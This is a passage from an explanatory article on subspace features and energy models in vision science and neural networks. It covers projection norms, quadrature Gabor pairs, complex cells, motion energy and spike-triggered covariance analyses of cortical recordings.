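# Energy models and subspace pooling: how invariant features are built and what they discard

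## What is a subspace feature, and what does its length tell you?

A subspace feature is a small group of directions in a vector space that a model treats as one unit. Its value is a vector with one number per direction, but many models that use subspace features pass on only the length of that vector. The idea came from vision research. Neurophysiologists found cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bar or edge of one orientation almost anywhere within a patch of the visual field, and modellers later found that a length computed over a group of filters behaves in much the same way. Statisticians then fitted such groups to photographs, and artificial neural network researchers have recently begun to use them too.

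### Vectors, filters and projections

A grey-scale image patch of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 brightness values, or a vector in a 1,024-dimensional space. A filter is another such vector, with one weight per pixel. Applying the filter means multiplying each brightness value by its weight and adding up the products, which gives the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ of the filter w with the input x. The inner product is large when bright pixels fall on positive weights and dark ones on negative weights, changes sign when the image turns into its photographic negative, and is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular. Vision researchers call this number a feature, and they use the same word for the filter that produces it, as Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) acknowledge in *Natural Image Statistics*.

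Several filters together span a subspace, the set of all weighted sums that one can make from them. The convenient way to describe a subspace is by an orthonormal basis, a set of filters w₁, …, w_b that each have length one and are all perpendicular to each other. The part of x that lies in the subspace, its projection, is then

p = ⟨w₁, x⟩w₁ + … + ⟨w_b, x⟩w_b,

and by Pythagoras its length, the projection norm, is

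‖p‖ = √(⟨w₁, x⟩² + … + ⟨w_b, x⟩²).

The square of this length is called the energy, a term only remotely related to energy in physics. In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer use the length or its square as the value of the whole feature, a principle they credit to the computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen.

The projection p is also the point in the subspace closest to x. The remainder, x − p, is perpendicular to the subspace, so ‖x‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖x − p‖². The energy, ‖p‖², therefore measures how much of ‖x‖² the subspace accounts for.

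Numbers make this easier to see. Take inputs with three coordinates, and let the subspace be the plane of the first two.

| Input | Projection | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 12) | (3, 4) | 5 | 53.1° |
| (5, 0, 12) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0° |
| (−3, −4, 12) | (−3, −4) | 5 | 233.1° |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 53.1° |
| (6, 8, 24) | (6, 8) | 10 | 53.1° |

The projections (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length but point in different directions. The direction is the within-subspace coordinate, and in a plane it is an angle. The length r and angle θ together preserve all the information, since the original pair is (r cos θ, r sin θ). Length alone discards more as the subspace grows, because specifying a direction in b dimensions takes b − 1 numbers. Hyvärinen and colleagues used four-dimensional subspaces for their main experiments on photographs, where taking the length reduces four numbers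 to one.

The last two rows of the table show another limitation, which is that very different inputs can have projections of the same length. The input (3, 4, 0) lies entirely in the plane, while (3, 4, 12) has only 25/169 of its energy there, about 15%, but both projections have length 5. Doubling an input also doubles the length of its projection without changing what the picture shows. A given length may therefore come from a low-contrast picture of exactly the right pattern or a high-contrast picture of mostly something else. Hyvärinen and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by rescaling each patch to even out its contrast before fitting subspaces.

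The plane's axes are arbitrary. If we replace them with the perpendicular unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the projection that had coordinates (3, 4) now has coordinates (5, 0), and the one that had (5, 0) now has (3, −4). Both lengths are still 5, and the angle between the two vectors is still 53.1°. Because the axes can be rotated freely, "angle zero" is a convention until something outside the subspace determines a reference direction.

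### What survives a rotation

A response is selective for a property if it changes when that property changes. A response f is invariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = f(x), so the output stays the same. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), where g may act differently on the output than on the input. The output then changes predictably, and one can infer the transformation from it.

A single filter cannot give a useful invariant response, because its output for −x is always minus its output for x, and the two are equal only when both are zero. An invariant feature therefore needs a nonlinear step, and taking the length of a projection is about the simplest one that works.

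How much does the length retain? Two vectors u and v in a b-dimensional subspace have equal norms exactly when a rotation or reflection of the subspace carries one to the other. Half of this is quick. A rotation or reflection is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, so ‖Qu‖² = uᵀQᵀQu = ‖u‖². For the converse, take two different vectors of equal length, write d = u − v for their difference, and reflect u in the mirror perpendicular to d. The reflection sends u to

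u − 2(⟨d, u⟩/⟨d, d⟩)d.

Because the lengths match, ⟨d, d⟩ = 2⟨d, u⟩, and the expression collapses to u − d, which is v. With u = (3, 4) and v = (5, 0), the difference is (−2, 4), the two inner products are 10 and 20, and the mirror does send (3, 4) to (5, 0). (In two or more dimensions a rotation alone would also do. In one dimension the only move available is a change of sign, and the norm is the absolute value.)

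A function that every rotation and reflection leaves unchanged must therefore take a single value on each sphere around the origin, so it can depend only on the norm. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *Scalars are universal*, give the general form of this classical theorem: a function of several vectors that does not change when the same rotation or reflection is applied to all of them depends only on their inner products. For one vector, the only inner product is its squared norm. For two vectors there is also ⟨u, v⟩, so the function can still depend on the angle between them, though not on the direction of either one alone. A model that reduces each input to its norm separately discards that relative angle as well.

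Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since any constant function is invariant. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) therefore adds the converse requirement that two inputs share an output only if one of the transformations maps one to the other. The paper calls a function that meets this requirement "selective", which is a stricter use of the word. The norm meets both requirements for vectors inside the subspace when the transformations are the full set of rotations and reflections.

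The length of a projection onto a subspace stays the same under every rotation within that subspace, but the transformations that matter in practice are usually far fewer. In a four-dimensional subspace, projections of the same length form a three-dimensional sphere, while sliding a picture steadily to one side moves its projection along only a single curve. Two inputs can therefore have projections of the same length even though no amount of sliding would turn one into the other. A plane mostly avoids this problem because a full turn covers every direction in it.

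An example from the textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues shows both the appeal and the drawback of subspaces. To detect a shape wherever it occurs, one can use copies of the shape at many positions as filters. The subspace they span contains the shape at each of those positions, and the average of two neighbouring copies approximates the shape at the positions in between fairly well. Hyvärinen and colleagues recommend subspaces for this ability to interpolate. But the same subspace also contains the shape on the left minus the shape on the right, and many other mixtures that don't look like a single copy of anything. These mixtures can have projections just as long as those of the shape itself.

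### Gabor filters and phase

The standard example of a within-subspace coordinate comes from gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark bands whose brightness follows a cosine wave. The spatial phase of a grating is the position of its bands within one cycle. A Gabor filter is a grating that fades out under a bell-shaped window, which in one dimension has the form

exp(−x²/σ²) · cos(ωx + ψ),

up to a scaling constant. Here σ sets the width of the window, ω the frequency of the wave and ψ its phase. In two dimensions the filter also has an orientation and a length along its stripes. With ψ = 0 it has a light stripe in the centre and dark flanks, and it gives a strong output for a bar. A quarter of a cycle further on it is light on one side and dark on the other, and gives a strong output for an edge. The window has its price: the narrower it is, the broader the range of frequencies to which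 the filter responds.

Phase turns out to be an angle in exactly the sense of the table above. By a school identity, a wave of amplitude A and phase ψ is a sum of two fixed waves a quarter cycle apart:

A cos(ωx + ψ) = A cos ψ · cos(ωx) + A sin ψ · cos(ωx + 90°).

All gratings of one frequency and orientation therefore lie in one plane. A grating's amplitude is the length of its vector, and its phase is the vector's angle. A grating of amplitude 5 has coordinates (5, 0) at phase zero and (3, 4) at a phase of 53.1°. Two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter cycle in phase are called a quadrature pair. They give a local version of this plane, and the energy model of the visual cortex squares their outputs and adds them.

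### Simple and complex cells

That model describes cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, neurophysiologists at Harvard, had reported before anyone wrote down the equations. For *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they recorded from 303 cortical cells in forty anaesthetized cats. They projected spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen in front of the animal and noted when a cell fired. A cell's receptive field is the region of the visual field where light can influence its firing.

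They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight boundaries between them. The effects of light add within a region and cancel between opposing regions, so a map of the regions can be used to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell will respond to other shapes. This is close to a description of an inner product, and Gabor functions were later found to fit the maps reasonably well. A simple cell's response depends strongly on the stimulus's position and orientation. Turning a slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly reduce or abolish the response.

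They called the other 70 cells complex. No map of excitatory and inhibitory spots predicted their responses, and small spots often produced no response. One of these cells, with a receptive field about 5 degrees across, fired vigorously at a black horizontal bar anywhere in the field but did not fire when the bar tilted by more than 10 degrees. It was as selective for orientation as a simple cell, but its response barely depended on the bar's position. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes the same difference using gratings, with simple cells selective for spatial phase and complex cells responding strongly over a wide range of phases.

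The counts are somewhat uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and conceded that some of them might have shown complex properties on closer study. The complex class was also broader than modellers' later mathematical idealization of it. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere along about 16 degrees of the visual field, and was excited if the light side was on the left and inhibited if it was on the right. Apart from overall brightness, reversing the two sides turns the pattern into its negative, and the norm of a projection is the same for both. A norm alone therefore cannot reproduce that cell's response, though it suits the typical complex cell described in the textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues, whose response hardly changes when a white bar becomes a black one.

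To explain complex cells, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each one receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. An edge anywhere in the complex cell's larger field would then excite some of those simple cells, and through them the complex cell. They called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally. They were struck that complex cells seemed "less selective in their responses" than the cells that feed them, because specificity tends to increase from the retina up to the simple cells. They guessed that the reason is that an animal has to recognize a form wherever it appears, and keeping thousands of cells for each form, one per position, would be wasteful.

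Their paper did not describe these responses mathematically, as *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses* points out. Later modellers described a simple cell by a single projection of the image, but found that one projection was not enough to describe a complex cell.

### Nuisance or content

The same geometry applies to artificial neural networks. Each layer of a network turns an input into a vector of numbers, its activations, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to recognizable properties of the input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with one coefficient for each direction. Some newer dictionaries use subspaces instead of single directions, and switch each subspace on or off according to the norm of the component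 inside it. As with complex cells in vision, the problem is then how to interpret the coordinates within each subspace.

Discarding these details can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Anselmi and colleagues consider images of p by p pixels that each show an object k pixels wide on a plain background. If an earlier step removes the object's position, a linear learner needs fewer examples by a factor of (p/k)², or 100 for a 10-pixel object in an image 100 pixels wide. This reduction depends on position being irrelevant to the task. *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* (2017) describes the ideal as invariance to changes that preserve an input's class and equivariance to changes that alter it, and warns that a classifier with complete invariance to rotation can fail outright. For example, such a classifier could not tell a handwritten 6 from a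 9, because each looks like the other upside down.

Whether the coordinate that the length leaves out is a nuisance or the content depends on what the feature is used for, and the geometry alone can't settle it. This applies to any subspace feature, in a cortex, an image model or a network. For example, the slant of a handwritten digit is a nuisance to a machine that sorts letters by postcode, but a handwriting examiner may need it.

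## How does the energy model respond to a pattern while ignoring its phase?

The energy model adds the squared outputs of a quadrature pair. For a grating of the right frequency and orientation, the total depends on the grating's contrast but not on where its bands fall. In 1985, the vision scientists Edward Adelson and James Bergen used the same calculation to detect motion.

### Two filters a quarter cycle apart

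Call the filter with a light stripe in the centre the even filter and its partner the odd filter. Scale both so that a grating of amplitude 1 gives an output of 1 when it lines up exactly with the filter. A grating of amplitude A and phase φ then gives A cos φ in the even filter and A sin φ in the odd one, and

(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A².

With A = 2 and φ = 30°, the outputs are 1.73 and 1, their squares are 3 and 1, and the energy is 4. Sliding the grating changes both outputs but not the energy. Either output alone would be unreliable for detecting the grating, since it varies between −2 and 2 and is zero twice in every cycle.

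The separation of a quarter cycle, or 90°, is essential for a pair. If the filters are only 60° apart, the outputs are A cos φ and A cos(φ − 60°), and the sum of their squares is

A²[1 + ½ cos(2φ − 60°)],

which swings between 0.5 and 1.5 times A². For the grating of amplitude 2:

| Phase of the grating | Filters 90° apart | Filters 60° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 75° | 0.27 + 3.73 = 4 | 0.27 + 3.73 = 4 |
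| 120° | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 165° | 3.73 + 0.27 = 4 | 3.73 + 0.27 = 4 |

For a general separation δ, the ½ in the formula becomes cos δ and the 60° becomes δ. If the separation is 10° away from a quarter cycle, the pair's energy therefore varies by about 17% above and below its mean.

Adding filters can correct for a poorly chosen phase separation. Adding a third filter at 120° to filters at 0° and 60° makes the total 1.5A² at every phase. Any larger set of filters spaced evenly over half a cycle also gives a constant total, but a quadrature pair is the smallest set that does.

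Pollen and Ronner (1981), in *Phase Relationships between Adjacent Simple Cells in the Visual Cortex*, gave the energy model a physiological motivation by reporting neighbouring simple cells whose receptive fields differed in phase by about a quarter cycle. DeAngelis, Ghose and colleagues, in *Functional Micro-Organization of Primary Visual Cortex*, found that nearby simple cells differ mostly in phase and that phase does not cluster. *Columnar organization of spatial phase in visual cortex* (2014) disputes the lack of clustering in cats, where vertically aligned neurons differed by less than a quarter cycle on average, though phase was still three times as diverse as preferred orientation. A complex cell could be phase invariant under either arrangement, as long as the simple cells it pools cover the range of phases.

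Filters also differ from neurons in that their outputs can be negative, while firing rates can't. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore represent each filter with two simple cells of opposite polarity. One cell passes on only the positive part of the filter's output, and the other passes on only the negative part, with its sign flipped. Squaring the two cells' outputs and adding them gives the square of the filter's output, so a quadrature pair becomes four cells with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Hyvärinen and colleagues also warn against reading the formula as a wiring diagram. Lochmann, Blanche and Butts (2013), in *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex*, likewise regard the energy model as a successful description that doesn't specify the underlying cortical circuit.

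### The energy as a quadratic form

Write the two filters as vectors w₁ and w₂ of length one. The energy of an image x is then

E(x) = (w₁ᵀx)² + (w₂ᵀx)² = xᵀMx, where M = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ.

An expression of this kind is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two brightness values. If the filters are perpendicular, M is the matrix P that projects onto their plane. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P = PᵀP, and

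xᵀPx = (Px)ᵀ(Px) = ‖Px‖².

This is the squared projection norm again. Every direction within the plane counts equally, so P has eigenvalue 1 throughout the plane and 0 perpendicular to it. Two unit filters 60° apart span the same plane, but their M has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and the response in the table varies between these two values. The defect is therefore in how the squares measure length, and replacing the filters with two perpendicular unit filters in the same plane fixes it.

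The entries of M show where the indifference to phase comes from. For gratings without a window, the weight on the product of the brightness at positions xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to

cos ωxᵢ cos ωxⱼ + sin ωxᵢ sin ωxⱼ = cos(ω(xᵢ − xⱼ)).

Only the distance between the two positions appears. Two bright points a full cycle apart raise the energy, as do two dark ones, and a bright and a dark point a full cycle apart lower it. Sliding the whole picture leaves all these distances as they were. (The algebra does not require the angle in the plane to be a phase. With steerable filters, whose subspace contains rotated copies of one pattern, it can be an orientation.)

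Because the energy model ignores phase, a line and an edge can have the same energy. When a thin bright line is centred on the filters, its symmetry makes the odd filter's output zero, while the even filter gives, say, 5. An edge through the same point is antisymmetric about its average brightness. If the even filter's weights sum to zero, the average brightness has no effect and only the odd filter responds to the edge. With the right contrast, that response is also 5. The even and odd outputs are then (5, 0) for the line and (0, 5) for the edge, and both energies are 25. A dark line at (−5, 0) and the reversed edge at (0, −5) have the same energy too. A later stage that receives only the energy therefore cannot distinguish these four patterns, even though their filter outputs differ.

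### Where the invariance is only approximate

Real filters have a limited width, and this spoils the result in several ways. Take the even and odd Gabor filters with the window exp(−x²/σ²). For a grating of the filters' own frequency, integrating over the window gives an energy proportional to

(1 + ε)² cos²φ + (1 − ε)² sin²φ, with ε = exp(−ω²σ²).

The error ε falls very quickly as the window widens. At ωσ = 2, where the window drops to 37% of its peak about a third of a cycle from the centre, the energy varies with phase by less than 4% above or below its mean. At ωσ = 1, the window is half as wide and hardly has room for a stripe, and the largest energy is nearly five times the smallest. The even Gabor's weights also do not quite sum to zero, so a uniform grey field produces some output from the even filter and none from the odd one.

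Shifting most patterns changes the energy because, unlike a grating, they do not extend indefinitely. A thin line at a distance s from the centre gives outputs proportional to exp(−s²/σ²) cos ωs and exp(−s²/σ²) sin ωs, up to sign. The energy is therefore exp(−2s²/σ²) times its value at the centre. It falls smoothly, without the ripples of the separate outputs, to 14% at s = σ and 0.03% at s = 2σ. The energy model thus tolerates shifts that are small compared with its window, but larger shifts require other units elsewhere in the image.

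Patterns with several frequencies cause trouble even when they stay inside the window. Suppose that two gratings of slightly different frequencies, k₁ and k₂, each produce a projection of length a. Sliding the picture by s turns one projection through the angle k₁s and the other through k₂s. The filters add the two vectors before any squaring, so the energy is

2a²[1 + cos((k₁ − k₂)s + c)],

where the constant c depends on the starting phases. It goes from 4a² when the vectors line up to zero when they oppose each other. Sliding a single grating never changes its energy, but sliding this mixture can abolish it. The change is slow if the frequencies are close, which is why the energy of a photograph varies more gently from place to place than the output of either filter. It is still far from constant.

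### Motion as orientation in space and time

Adelson and Bergen's model appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the Optical Society of America* with several related models. In their review *Motion psychophysics*, Burr and Thompson (2011) call 1985 a landmark year for the field. In many earlier theories, the visual system finds a feature in one frame of a film, matches it with a feature in the next, and divides the distance between them by the time. This matching is hard to define for a stimulus such as a rapid sequence of random stripes, yet people still see motion in it.

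Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, detect motion without matching. When the position of a vertical bar is plotted against time, a stationary bar makes a strip parallel to the time axis, and a moving bar makes a strip whose slant depends on its velocity. Detecting motion is then the same problem as detecting the orientation of a stripe in a picture, and a filter with slanted light and dark regions in space-time can do it. In a film, the moving bar makes a staircase instead of a smooth strip, but the two have nearly the same coarse structure, so a coarse filter responds to both.

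The frame rate a film needs to look continuous depends on the limits of the viewer's vision. *A look at motion in the frequency domain*, a 1983 NASA memorandum by Andrew Watson and Albert Ahumada, gives the required rate as the highest flicker rate the viewer can resolve, plus the pattern's speed times the highest spatial frequency the viewer can resolve. For example, with limits of 30 cycles per second and 6 cycles per degree, a pattern moving at 5 degrees per second needs 60 frames per second.

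A slanted filter is awkward to build directly, because each position in the receptive field would need its own time course. A separable filter, which multiplies one spatial profile by one temporal profile, is much easier to build, but it responds equally to leftward and rightward motion. Adelson and Bergen build slanted filters by adding and subtracting separable ones, an approach they credit to Watson and Ahumada's memorandum.

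Leave out the windows for a moment, and take cos ωx and sin ωx as the spatial profiles and cos Ωt and sin Ωt as the temporal ones. There are four products:

- A = cos ωx cos Ωt
- A′ = cos ωx sin Ωt
- B = sin ωx cos Ωt
- B′ = sin ωx sin Ωt

Adding and subtracting these in pairs gives four slanted filters, by the trigonometric angle-sum identities. A + B′ = cos(ωx − Ωt) and A′ − B = −sin(ωx − Ωt) form a quadrature pair for rightward motion. A − B′ = cos(ωx + Ωt) and A′ + B = sin(ωx + Ωt) form a quadrature pair for leftward motion.

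For their simulations, Adelson and Bergen used the second and third derivatives of a bell curve as spatial profiles, and for the temporal ones

f(t) = (kt)ⁿ e^(−kt) [1/n! − (kt)²/(n + 2)!],

with n = 3 for the faster response and n = 5 for the slower. Each rises, falls and dips below zero before it dies away. They saw nothing special in these functions and described the resulting pairs as only approximately in quadrature. The spatial profiles illustrate why. Their phases differ by exactly 90°, but the gain of a second derivative grows with the square of spatial frequency (apart from the common effect of the bell curve) and that of a third derivative with the cube. One can equalize the gains at a single frequency, but at twice that frequency one filter will be twice as strong as the other.

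### Squaring, summing and subtracting

When a grating drifts to the right, the outputs of the rightward pair oscillate, but the sum of their squares stays constant. This is consistent with the steady appearance of the motion and the steady firing of many complex cells. Adelson and Bergen call the sum motion energy, and suggest that a square root or other compression might then be applied to it.

As a grating drifts, its projection onto the plane of the two filters moves around a circle. The radius gives the energy, which leaves out the rate of turning. That rate is the grating's temporal frequency, equal to its spatial frequency times its speed, so a grating of 2 cycles per degree moving at 3 degrees per second goes round 6 times a second. Watson and Ahumada (1985), in *Model of human visual-motion sensing*, use linear, direction-selective sensors, and the temporal frequency of each sensor's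 response encodes one component of the velocity. A second stage combines the components. Burr and Thompson point out that this model does not square the sensors' outputs. It therefore keeps the oscillation that Adelson and Bergen remove, and recovers speed from it.

Motion energy alone is a poor measure of speed because a low-contrast grating at the unit's preferred speed can produce as much energy as a high-contrast grating at another speed. Adelson and Bergen propose comparing the responses of a leftward, a rightward and a stationary unit. Changing the contrast multiplies all three responses by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. At low contrast or high speed, however, the denominator of such a ratio becomes small and the speed estimate becomes unreliable.

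The last step of the model is to subtract leftward from rightward energy. The result, the opponent energy, is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion and zero for a stationary pattern. One reason for the subtraction is that people do not usually see two similar gratings sliding through each other in opposite directions. They see a single grating that flickers in place. The formula agrees, because

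cos ωx cos Ωt = ½ cos(ωx − Ωt) + ½ cos(ωx + Ωt),

so the flickering grating has an energy of ¼ in each direction and an opponent energy of zero. The motion aftereffect, in which a still scene seems to drift after one has watched steady motion the other way, also points to a balance between opposed signals.

### Why reversing the contrast reverses the motion

The energy model accounts for reverse phi, an illusion that the psychologist Stuart Anstis described in 1970. A random pattern of black and white bars jumps to the right in small steps, and black and white swap at every step. Observers often see the pattern move left.

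If each jump moves one grating in the pattern 60° to the right, reversing its contrast adds another 180°, so its phase advances by 240°. This looks exactly the same as a step of 120° to the left. At ten steps per second, the rightward motion has a temporal frequency of 6.7 cycles per second and the leftward motion 3.3, so a filter that is more sensitive to slow changes will respond more to the leftward motion. The same holds for every grating that a jump moves by less than half a cycle, and Anstis had remarked that the lower spatial frequencies really do move backwards.

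In Adelson and Bergen's simulation, an opponent unit gave mainly rightward responses to the ordinary sequence and mainly leftward ones to the reversed sequence. The leftward response varied in strength from place to place, and the patches of leftward energy themselves drifted to the right, roughly as people report. The match is qualitative, and the simulated units covered only one frequency band. Adelson and Bergen had no complete theory of how the brain combines many such bands into one percept, and they did not claim to fully predict the appearance.

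The model also fails to detect some other moving patterns. Adelson and Bergen conceded that it cannot detect the drifting beats between two superimposed gratings, which contain no energy at the beat frequency. In 1988 Charles Chubb and George Sperling constructed families of stimuli that have no net motion energy in either direction but clearly seem to move. They proposed inserting a rectifier, which makes negative outputs zero or positive, between an initial set of filters and the energy calculation. Burr and Thompson describe a long dispute over whether the brain has a separate system for such "second-order" motion. They think the strongest evidence for one comes from patients who have lost the ability to see one kind of motion but not the other.

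### The same answer as a correlation detector

An older model, which Werner Reichardt developed in studies of insect vision, multiplies the signal from one point in the visual field by a delayed signal from a neighbouring point. It is defined without energy or quadrature. If a bar moves from the neighbouring point to the first one in a time equal to the delay, both signals are large at once.

A mirror-image unit does the same for the opposite direction. Subtracting one unit's product from the other's cancels the response to a flash that reaches both points at the same time.

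Now let A, A′, B and B′ stand for the outputs of the four separable filters. The letters A and B mark the two spatial profiles, and the prime marks the slower temporal response, which acts as the delay. The Reichardt detector computes AB′ − A′B. The opponent energy is

[(A + B′)² + (A′ − B)²] − [(A − B′)² + (A′ + B)²] = 4(AB′ − A′B),

because all the squares cancel and only the cross terms remain. With outputs A = 3, A′ = 1, B = 1 and B′ = 2, the rightward energy is 25, the leftward energy is 5 and their difference is 20, which is four times 6 − 1. Apart from the factor of four, the two models have the same output for every possible input.

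The identity holds for any spatial and temporal profiles, provided each slanted filter combines exactly two separable ones, but it applies only to the final output. The product AB′ equals [(A + B′)² − (A − B′)²]/4, so it already mixes the two directions, unlike the rightward energy. A threshold partway through the calculation would therefore affect the two models differently. Adelson and Bergen note that people can detect leftward and rightward motion independently at very low contrast, which fits more easily with a model that computes a separate energy for each direction.

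Recordings from cells in the cortex can test for the same difference. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, showed that the energy model's stage before the subtraction matches no stage of the Reichardt detector. They found that direction-selective complex cells in cats responded much as the energy model predicts for that stage.

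## Do recordings from complex cells fit a two-filter energy model?

Recordings from complex cells in cats and monkeys partly fit the two-filter energy model. They support two parts of it: the cells tolerate changes of phase, and they combine the outputs of filters roughly by squaring and adding. But in long recordings, most complex cells need more than two filters, and many also have filters that suppress firing, which the two-filter model leaves out. The number of filters found depends heavily on the test and on the length of the recording.

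### Drifting gratings

The simplest test is to slide a grating across the receptive field and track the firing rate. F0 is the mean rate, and F1 is the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle of the grating. An ideal energy unit fires steadily, so F1/F0 is zero. A simple cell that passes on only the positive part of one filter's output fires for half of each cycle, and its F1/F0 is π/2, or about 1.57. If it also squares that output, the ratio is about 1.70. Experimenters usually call a cell simple if its ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below.

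A low ratio is weaker evidence for the energy model than it looks. Suppose that a cell squares the output of a single filter. Its response to a grating of amplitude A and phase φ is

A² cos²φ = ½A²(1 + cos 2φ).

This response falls to zero twice in every cycle, so it is far from phase invariant. But all of its modulation is at twice the grating's frequency, so F1 is zero. A low F1/F0 ratio shows that a cell responds equally to a grating and its negative, but the ratio does not distinguish a single squared filter from a quadrature pair.

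### Pairs of bars

Two bars shown together reveal more than single bars do. If a filter's outputs to the two bars alone are a and b, its squared output to both is (a + b)². Subtracting the squared responses to each bar alone, a² and b², leaves the interaction, 2ab. This is positive if both bars fall on parts of the filter with the same sign, and negative if the signs differ.

The interaction between two bars, summed over a quadrature pair, is twice the entry of the matrix M for their positions, so without a window it depends only on the distance between the bars. The energy model therefore predicts that a single bar excites the cell wherever it falls, but that adding a second bar half a cycle away cancels the effect. If the filter outputs are (3, 4) for one bar and (−3, −4) for the other, each bar alone has an energy of 25, and the two together have an energy of 0.

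Emerson and colleagues ran this test on seven complex cells from cats, five of them direction-selective. They filled the receptive field with 16 adjacent bars that changed at random between dark, grey and light every 16 milliseconds, and extracted the interactions between bars statistically. The responses to single bars did not reveal the preferred direction, but the interactions did. Plotted against the bars' separation in space and time, they formed a slanted ridge of facilitation with a valley of suppression on each side, as the energy model predicts for a direction-selective unit. For the cell they describe in most detail, the pattern was much the same around every position in the receptive field.

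The recordings differed from the model in two ways. One of the five direction-selective cells had almost no interaction at zero separation, where squaring should produce a large one, possibly because its response saturated. More importantly, a single bar excited the cell over a larger region than one pair of filters could cover, even though the interactions matched that pair well. Emerson and colleagues concluded that a complex cell pools an array of subunits, smaller filters spread across its receptive field. They cite 1978 work by Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst, also on complex cells in cats, as support.

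### Working backwards from the spikes

Neither test recovers the filters. To estimate them, experimenters show a cell thousands of random patterns and average those that came just before a spike. For a cell with one filter and a one-sided response, this spike-triggered average is proportional to the filter. For an ideal energy unit, the average is flat if each pattern and its negative are equally common among the stimuli, because the two have the same energy, trigger equally many spikes, and cancel. For example, patterns with projections (3, 4) and (−3, −4) onto the two filters average to (0, 0).

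They do not cancel in the spike-triggered covariance, which averages products of coordinates. Both of these projections contribute the products 9, 12 and 16. To see what the covariance looks like, suppose that the stimuli are Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, and that the firing rate is proportional to the energy in a subspace of b dimensions. The mean energy is b. For a coordinate u along one direction in the subspace, the mean of u² times the energy is

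E[u⁴] + (b − 1)E[u²]² = 3 + (b − 1) = b + 2.

Dividing by the mean energy gives the variance of the spike-triggering stimuli in that direction, 1 + 2/b. In directions perpendicular to the subspace the variance stays at 1. The whole covariance matrix is therefore

C = I + (2/b)P,

where I is the identity matrix and P projects onto the subspace. For a quadrature pair the variance doubles within the plane and is unchanged outside it. A principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of unusually high or low variance, will find the plane.

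It will not find the cell's own filters. In this ideal case the variance is equal in every direction within the plane, so any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. Even when the variances are unequal, the recovered axes are perpendicular, so two unit filters 60° apart would come back as their rescaled sum and difference. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, state the general rule that the data determine the subspace, but many different sets of filters span it.

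The formula also explains why short recordings reveal few filters. With two equally strong filters, the variance along each is 100% above normal, but with eight it is only 25% above. When filters are unequal, the excess variance along each is proportional to its weight, so weak ones are easily lost in the sampling noise. The variance along suppressive filters is below normal, because patterns that drive them strongly tend to prevent spikes. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, point out that the original method is guaranteed to find the right subspace only for Gaussian stimuli, but many experiments use black and white bars or photographs.

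### How many filters?

Early results seemed to support the energy model. In 2002, Touryan, Lau and Dan applied spike-triggered covariance to complex cells in cats. According to Rust and colleagues' summary of that work, most cells had just two excitatory filters, and none had a suppressive one.

Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, showed small patches of natural images to anaesthetized cats and corrected for the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Of the 26 complex cells they analysed this way, 17 had two significant filters. These resembled Gabor filters of similar orientation and frequency, about 90° apart in phase, which is close to the quadrature pair in the energy model. The other nine cells had only one significant filter.

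Rust and colleagues later made longer recordings, showing random black and white bars to anaesthetized macaques and collecting an average of 55,000 spikes per cell. (A cell firing at the median rate in the cat experiments, 6 spikes per second, would produce about 6,000 in one run of the natural images.) They analysed 18 simple and 41 complex cells. Every simple cell had between one and three excitatory filters in addition to its spike-triggered average, and many complex cells had more than the two the energy model allows. One typical complex cell had seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters. Of the 59 cells, 41 had at least one suppressive filter.

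Extra filters could be artefacts, for instance of small eye movements or bursts of spikes. Rust and colleagues simulated the eye movements and found that they would produce few false filters. They got better evidence by playing the filters back as movies to a subset of the complex cells. For one cell, the two-filter model predicted only a weak response to a movie of the sixth excitatory filter, but the cell responded robustly, as the full model predicted.

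The cat and macaque results probably differ mostly because of the amount of data. When Lochmann and colleagues reanalysed the macaque recordings, they found a neat quadrature pair in one complex cell using 6% of its spikes (8,423), but eight significant filters using all 117,097. Sampling noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of spikes, so the full recording could reveal effects nearly four times weaker. For this cell, the improvement in prediction over a constant firing rate was more than twice as large with all eight filters as with the original pair.

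### Many small energy units

The extra filters have many lobes and spread across the receptive field, and some are weak in the middle and strong at the edges. Simple cells rarely have receptive fields like that, so these filters are unlikely to describe a complex cell's actual inputs.

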